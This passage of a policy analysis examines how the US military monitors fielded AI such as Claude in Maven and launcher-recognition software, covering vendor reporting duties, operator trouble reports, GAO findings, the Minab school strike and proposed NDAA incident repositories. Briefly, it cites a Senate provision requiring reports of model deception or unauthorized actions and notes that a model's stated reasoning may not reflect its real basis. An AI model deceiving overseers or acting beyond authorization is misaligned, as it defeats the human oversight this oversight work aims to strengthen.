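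Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about performance. The company believed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and Amodei told Michael that its proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A military customer should want that kind of information from a vendor. But because Anthropic made the restriction a condition of use, the argument became about who decides how Claude is used, and the department had less reason to treat the warning as a technical claim that its testers could check.

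The dispute may also discourage vendors from asking how their models are performing. During an earlier operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a defense software vendor about Claude's use. Michael's memo listed this as one reason the company was a greater risk. The record before the California court did not show whether the executive was worried about legality, Claude's ability to do the task or something else. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

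Checking whether a model ranked targets correctly requires an engineer to ask many of the same questions as checking whether the targets were permitted. After this case, a cautious company might tell its staff to avoid both checks. There is no good evidence that any vendor has done so, and OpenAI's arrangement suggests that the Pentagon does not object to a vendor's engineers working close to its operations.

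OpenAI seems to have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs and updates its own safety software, while Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract, subject to some limits, and the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. OpenAI's arrangement is encouraging for monitoring, because it suggests that a vendor that accepts the Pentagon's terms on use may still be able to negotiate access to performance data.

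CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that openly stated contract limits can now count as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, but Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar concern in her dissent. A vendor could reduce this risk by presenting its warnings as test results. It could report, for example, that the model misidentified 12 of 100 launchers in poor light, and leave the decision about use to the commander.

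Removing a vendor also interrupts monitoring. In March the department's Chief Information Officer gave Components 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether Claude is still part of Maven. If the program saved a sample of Claude's prompts and had people mark the answers, it can compare Claude with any model that has replaced it. Anthropic offered its engineers' support for the transition in March, and they could have helped prepare this comparison.

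### Duties to report

OpenAI's published contract language requires testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "before deployment" and cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The language omits the directive's requirement to monitor weapons afterward. OpenAI believes its contract holds the department to the 2023 standards even if the department later changes them. If that is right, the testing rule would still apply if the directive were weakened, but OpenAI would not have to report a decline in performance.

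The full contract may contain stricter terms than the excerpts. The California court described Anthropic's part in the department's evaluations as responding to feedback and requests. A company can do that faithfully without ever volunteering, for example, that its latest model makes more mistakes with map coordinates. Other procurement clauses may require some vendors to report some defects, whether or not their contracts mention AI.

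The government does have to keep its own records on vendors. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that under standard procurement contracts, officials assess a contractor's performance at least once a year, and other buyers use the assessments when they choose vendors. If an Army office recorded in an assessment that the launcher software's precision had fallen from 90% to 80%, the vendor would have a strong reason to fix it. But the office would have to measure the drop first, and the public cannot get these assessments through a freedom of information request.

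A useful reporting duty would depend on what the vendor can see. The contractor that runs the launcher software could report the software's precision every month. Anthropic could not have done that for Claude in Maven, but it could have reported faults found in its own tests or by other customers, and described what changed in each new version. For a vendor to report more, the Army or the department would have to send results back to it.

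Such a reporting duty should also continue during a dispute. Standard defense contracts require a vendor to keep working while a dispute is pending, Trope explains, so a vendor would still owe a monthly report during a lawsuit. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic and other AI companies are generally outside those rules, so officials would have to add both the reporting requirement and the duty to keep working to those agreements.

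### Whether vendors should do the monitoring

The best argument for vendor monitoring is that a vendor with many customers can see rare faults. Suppose a model swaps two digits in a map coordinate once in every 2,000 answers. A headquarters that asks 100 questions a day would get the error about once every 20 days, and would probably assume it was a typing mistake. If the vendor's other customers get ten million similar answers a day, the same fault occurs 5,000 times daily, and the vendor has a good chance of finding the pattern.

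The vendor's engineers know how they trained the model, so they can often find the cause of a problem faster than a government team. But results from other customers do not always apply to military use. The government version of Claude differed from the commercial one, and a civilian company is unlikely to ask about rocket launchers, so the vendor needs military data for those questions.

Secrecy makes it difficult for vendors to monitor military AI. Prompts from a headquarters can reveal which targets it is considering, so a vendor cannot copy them to its commercial network to compare them with other customers' prompts. Cleared engineers can read the prompts on the classified network, but they may be unable to tell most of their colleagues what they found. These engineers could still test whether a fault the company has found elsewhere also affects the military's version.

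Vendors also have a commercial interest in reporting good results. A company that reports a drop in precision may lose its next contract to a competitor that took no measurements, so the military should score the systems itself, even where the vendor has better tools.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues for military control in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It says a vendor's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. This is a convincing argument against letting a vendor change a targeting model during an operation without permission. It is much weaker against letting a cleared engineer read the logs, because reading them doesn't require the power to change the model.

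Vendors can also leave. Google worked on image recognition for Project Maven, then declined to seek further contracts after thousands of its employees protested. A program that relied on one company's engineers to interpret its results could lose that knowledge when the contract ended. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on getting the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without the original vendor. Those rights would help with a small vehicle-detection model, which another company could retrain on forest images. They would be harder to use for a model like Claude, because few organizations could retrain it and Anthropic is unlikely to give a competitor the weights.

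For most systems, the military should keep the logs and score a sample, while the vendor's cleared engineers get read-only access to find the cause of any decline. The vendor should then deliver the fix as a new version, which the military tests against the old one before installing it.

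## Reports from operators and commands, and the proposed incident repository

The people who use a fielded AI system are often the first to see it make a mistake, but they have no single place to report it. Their reports may go to a program office, a safety office, their own unit or the staff who assess civilian harm, and rules requiring any of them to record what the AI did are hard to find. Committees in both houses of Congress have proposed a central repository of AI incidents. Neither proposal appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

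### What users see and what they miss

An operator can see at once that the Army's launcher-recognition software has marked a hay trailer as a launcher. She may also know things that the log does not contain. For example, the log might show that she rejected 40 marks in an hour, but not that the sun was low and every trailer cast a long shadow.

Workarounds are even harder to find in a log. A crew might restart the software every two hours because it slows down, or agree to ignore every mark near a farm. Both habits keep the mission going and hide the fault from anyone who checks only whether the mission succeeded. Ignoring the marks is also dangerous if the enemy parks launchers near farms.

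Users rarely report vehicles that the software never showed them, but a unit can estimate how many it is missing by having an analyst search a sample of footage with the boxes switched off. Suppose the model finds 60 vehicles, the analyst finds 80, and 48 are on both lists. The analyst found 48 of the model's 60, or 80%. If the two miss vehicles independently, her 80 are also about 80% of the total:

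$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 80}{48} = 100$$

The model and the analyst together found 92 vehicles, so both missed about eight. Such estimates are usually too low, because some vehicles, such as a truck under a camouflage net, are hard for both to find.

The number of complaints can also be misleading. Suppose a unit sends in 30 complaints in a month when the launcher software makes 3,000 detections, and 10 in a later month when it makes 500. Complaints have fallen by two-thirds, perhaps only because crews are using the software less, but the rate per detection has doubled from 1% to 2%.

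### Where reports go now

Four existing channels could carry news of an AI failure:

| Channel | What usually starts it | What it could show about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble report to the program office | A user notices a fault | The most, if the form asks for the software version and a copy of the screen |
| Safety mishap report | An accident injures someone or damages property | The software's part, if investigators treat it as a possible cause |
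| After-action review | An exercise or operation ends | Whatever the participants bring up |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Someone reports that an operation hurt civilians | How the military chose the target, if investigators ask for those records |

It is unclear whether any of these has a standard field for an AI model's version or output. They also all depend on someone noticing a problem. A model that goes from finding 90 of every 100 vehicles to finding 60 causes no accident and may never come up in a review.

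Trouble reports are the most useful reports for monitoring because they go to people who can have the model fixed. But users have little reason to write one if they can reject a bad detection in a second. Suppose twelve crews see the software wrongly mark hay trailers. One reports it to the program office, two mention it in after-action reviews, and nine say nothing. The program office then has one complaint, which looks like an isolated error, instead of twelve from different places.

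A civilian-harm assessment may be the best way to learn how a particular strike went wrong. But investigators first ask whether a US operation harmed civilians, and they can answer yes without finding out why a building was on the target list. The Senate's defense bill would require a report on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out its own instruction on civilian harm.

### GAO and the Navy on user feedback

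In December 2025 GAO published a review of weapons-testing policy, separate from its later audit of DOT&E. The review compared the policies of the Pentagon and the military departments with the practices of leading companies, and examined documents from eight weapon programs. Among other practices, those companies repeatedly ask users for feedback while a product is still changing.

GAO found that Pentagon policies generally did not require testers to do this. There were partial exceptions for urgent purchases and for programs on the software pathway, which must have a user agreement. In that agreement, the program manager and the organization that wants the software commit to keeping users involved and settle who decides whether the software is ready for operations. None of the Navy test plans GAO reviewed explained how users' feedback would inform repeated testing, nor did the plans for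 new F-22 sensors.

Four of GAO's 13 recommendations were about this problem. GAO asked the Pentagon, Air Force, Army and Navy to require "end user agreements" in test plans, with a process for getting users' views throughout testing. The Pentagon, Air Force and Army agreed at least in part. The Navy refused, and the Pentagon reported the refusal in the department's formal reply.

The Navy argued that its policy already tells programs to work with fleet operators, among others, to identify the tasks, measures and conditions for a test. GAO replied that this is not equivalent to an end-user agreement. GAO is right, because a sailor who helps choose the measures has not agreed to report later problems, such as software that keeps mistaking fishing boats for patrol boats.

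By March 2026 the Navy planned to recommend that program managers invite fleet representatives onto their test teams, but had set no date. GAO reported that all 13 recommendations were still open. The Pentagon and the Air Force expected to revise their testing policies by the end of 2026, and the Army by the end of 2027.

These recommendations cover feedback during testing, so they would be of limited help with monitoring after fielding. A program could sign an agreement, listen to its users for two years, and stop on the day it fields the system. The simplest improvement would be to keep the agreement in force after that and give a named person in each unit a few hours a month to write reports. GAO did not look specifically at AI, and eight programs are too few to show how common good feedback is.

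### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the article's title goes further than anything it has published.

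Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but it may be right. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know what role, if any, Claude played.

The explanations in the press are compatible. If a database still listed a building as military years after it became a school, software could rank the building correctly according to the database, and an officer could approve it because the software ranked it highly. Or the building could have been on a list that people made before the war, in which case the software may have had no influence.

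Newsweek also reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds or less. But many teams may have worked in parallel, and some may have reviewed their targets weeks earlier, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking the school.

To find out whether AI contributed, investigators would need several kinds of records:

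- the target's entry in the database, with the date of its latest image and every change to it
- the inputs and outputs of each piece of software that handled the target, with version numbers and times
- any prompts and answers, if a language model was involved
- what the officers saw, changed and approved, and when
- any warnings about the site, and who received them
- the intended aim point and the place where the weapon hit.

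Different records would point to different causes:

| What the records might show | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| People chose the site first, and the software changed nothing | AI probably did not contribute to the choice |
| The software moved the site up the list because of old information | Bad information and AI both contributed |
| The software had a recent image of a school and still listed the site | An error in the AI or in the way engineers connected it to the data |
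| The software flagged a doubt, and an officer dismissed it | A human error, perhaps made worse by the screen's design or lack of time |
| The weapon hit something other than its aim point | The weapon's guidance or the aiming, and not the choice of target |

Investigators could also rerun the same software version with the original information, and then with a current image. If the site drops off the list the second time, the old information helped put it there. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so investigators would have to run that part of the test many times. Even then, they would need the officers' records to learn whether the ranking affected the decision.

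If the software did contribute, performance drift might not be the cause. A system can work exactly as it did when officials approved it and still produce a terrible result from stale data. A monthly check of labeled detections would not catch this. Someone would have to check the age of the information behind each target, and that job probably belongs to the intelligence staff who maintain the database.

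### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would require the Pentagon to keep some of these records. It has a long section on autonomous weapons and military AI (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, that section largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft.

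The Secretary of Defense would have to set up a central **incident repository**. Reportable events would include:

- malfunctions that affect the use of force
- unintended or unusual behavior
- cases where a system selects a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacks it
- failures in the interaction between people and machines that affect control
- other safety events that the Secretary chooses.

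The third item is especially useful. If the launcher software marks a hay trailer and the operator rejects it, the error causes no harm but could count as a near miss. Read literally, the item could also require a report for every false detection. If a unit's software makes 3,000 detections a month with 90% precision, 300 of them are errors, and nobody would read that many reports. The Pentagon would need a rule for grouping them, such as one report when the same error appears five times in a week.

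The bill would also require systems to keep records of target-selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail to review an attack afterward, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". That qualifier allows for a cheap munition that destroys its own recorder, but a program could also use it to justify keeping fewer records on a headquarters system with plenty of storage. A language model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer, so its inputs and model version would be a more reliable record.

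DOT&E would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions, whether or not they are on its oversight list. This would close the gap for cheap drones, at least on paper. The directive's duties to collect data and provide for monitoring would also become law. But DOT&E may not have the staff for this after the 2025 cuts. The Director could name a designee, so much of the work would probably go back to the services' own testers.

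The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would become law, including the check that a monitoring regime is in place before fielding, so the Pentagon could no longer drop that check by rewriting the directive. Approvals would also expire after three years, adding a later check that the directive lacks.

However, a vendor that updates its model every six weeks would release about 26 versions in the three years between reviews, and the bill would treat any "substantially similar variant" as already approved. The bill would also make the review less independent. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone else the Secretary chooses, would conduct both reviews in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Under Secretary for Policy would lose the role the directive gives that office.

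The section covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, including software that helps validate a target. It seems to include a headquarters program that only recommends targets, which the directive probably leaves out. But the same program could also fall under one of the listed exceptions, for "systems that are not weapon systems". These exceptions apply to the review and the record-keeping but not to the repository. An officer might therefore have to report that the program recommended a school, even though this law didn't require anyone to keep the data that would explain why. Congress could fix this by removing the exception for targeting software.

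A separate section of the Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report security incidents and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorized actions. It would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk. The section would add some of the vendor reporting that OpenAI's published contract excerpts lack. Contractors would have to report an ordinary fall in accuracy only if it could materially affect the contract, national security or military operations.

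### The House text

The House proposal covers much more AI. In May 2026 a subcommittee published its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. That part would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in any of the department's AI systems, including a supply chatbot or a surveillance model. The full committee's bill kept the program, MeriTalk reported, but the program's wording may have changed since May.

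| | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's text |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI for lethal targeting | All AI systems in the department |
| Worse performance | Reportable if it fits a category such as a malfunction affecting the use of force | Reportable if it materially reduces mission performance or reliability |
| Near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Who runs it | The Secretary, with no office named | An official whom the Secretary designates |
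| Access to evidence | Systems keep target-selection records where practicable | The program has a way to get logs, system data and model information |
| Response | Analysis, with findings shared across the department | Can include retesting and limits on use |
| Protection from retaliation | Operators who raise concerns about reliability or the interface | Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors |
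| Report to Congress | Yearly until 2037 | Yearly from 2027 to 2031, with the number of incidents |

The House text is better for monitoring because it directly covers a loss of performance. A model that drops from identifying 90 vehicles in 100 to identifying 60 would qualify, even if it has nothing to do with a weapon. A slow decline fits less well because the text defines an incident as "an event", and if the model misses one more vehicle in 100 each month, it is hard to say which month contains the event.

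The designated official would classify incidents as local, program-level or department-wide. For department-wide incidents, the Secretary would have to require a written plan and proof that its fixes were in place before operations continued. The text qualifies the fixes with "if any", which weakens the requirement because a plan with no fixes would leave nothing to validate. Still, the provision comes closer than the Senate text to giving someone the job of stopping a faulty system.

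In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*, Brown calls the House program the first of its kind but notes that many details remain vague. For example, the text sets no number of days for "prompt" reporting and gives the program no budget. Another section would let programs pay for any stage of software's life from operations, procurement or research funds, so an office could retrain a model without first settling whether the work counts as maintenance or development.

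The House would leave the senior review in Pentagon policy but order the department to update Directive 3000.09 within a year. The update would have to cover software that recommends targets, which the Senate addresses less clearly, and set timelines for reviewing approved systems again. However, the Pentagon would write the rules itself and could relax them later.

### Where the bill stands

The House committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its draft six days later. On July 14 a vote to open debate in the full Senate, which needed 60 votes to pass, failed with 50 in favor and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

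The House and Senate were negotiating a joint text of the authorization bill in October. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the authorization bill by its Senate number. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that on December 3 lawmakers were still deciding whether the authorization bill should include added controls on chip exports. It is unclear which AI provisions, if any, the joint text contains. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, members will have to introduce it again.

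### Who would report, and who could read the reports

Neither text names the person who must report an incident. The Senate bill directs the Secretary to set up procedures "requiring the reporting of incidents", and the House text is similar. A unit might therefore assume that the program office will report an incident when the program office doesn't know about it.

Under a workable rule, whoever notices a problem would send a few lines with the time, the place and what happened, and the program office would add the software version and logs within a week. The Secretary could make this binding on combatant commands, which answer to him. This would improve on Directive 3000.09, which does not require commanders to report that a weapon is getting worse.

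The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to follow the example of aviation safety reporting where practicable. In the best-known US civilian system, pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA does not license or fine pilots, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. The military equivalent would be an office that neither buys the AI nor decides promotions. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, would be the best fit if it had enough staff.

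People who report incidents are harder to protect when someone has died. If an operator reports that she approved a strike on a school because the software ranked it first, investigators may want to use the report against her. The House text protects her from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", which would still allow a case based on other evidence. That seems fair, but operators will be less frank if they don't trust the distinction. The aviation system handles this partly by leaving accidents and crimes to other investigators, and the Pentagon could do the same.

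Both bills are also unclear about who could read individual entries. The Senate committee wants "appropriate findings" shared across the department, subject to classification. The official in the House bill would issue alerts and guidance. Neither bill gives vendors, DOT&E or other units a right to see the original reports, and Congress would receive yearly reports, not the individual entries.

Secrecy is a reasonable concern, because an entry stating that the launcher software ignores vehicles under blue tarpaulins would help an enemy. But if only a few people at headquarters can read the entry, the next unit will make the same mistake. The repository's staff could send a short classified warning to every unit with that software version and keep the images and names in a restricted file. The vendor's cleared engineers would need access to enough of that file to reproduce the error.

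Outsiders would learn little from a count of incidents alone. A unit that reports 50 may have worse software than one that reports five, or it may be more honest. The yearly reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of detections or hours of use.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command might do

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could receive many of the reports about drones. Vincent describes a November 30 memo that sets the command's first deadlines. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. It also planned to direct the services on new robotics career fields by December 4.

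Those career fields offer a good opportunity for monitoring. The services could train drone operators to save the right log and write a useful report, as they train mechanics to record faults. An operator who spends years with such systems is also more likely to notice when one changes.

Vincent's account of the memo does not mention monitoring or incident reports. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and win the "cost exchange", meaning US drones should cost less than what they destroy. Sustaining a drone could include checking its software, but the mission does not require it.

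Setting up the command requires legislation. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would create a robotics and autonomous systems command whose responsibilities would include joint training and doctrine. The committee wrote the bill before Hegseth announced his plan in September, and it is unclear whether Congress will merge the two. The memo notes that Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

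The command would be a good place to collect and compare reports from drone units, but it shouldn't keep the only copy. If it gains the power to buy drones, a report of a faulty one will reflect badly on its own purchase, as it does for a program office. The command could be required to forward every report to the repository within a few days. Reports about Maven and the department's chatbots would need another route, because the command's mission covers only unmanned systems.
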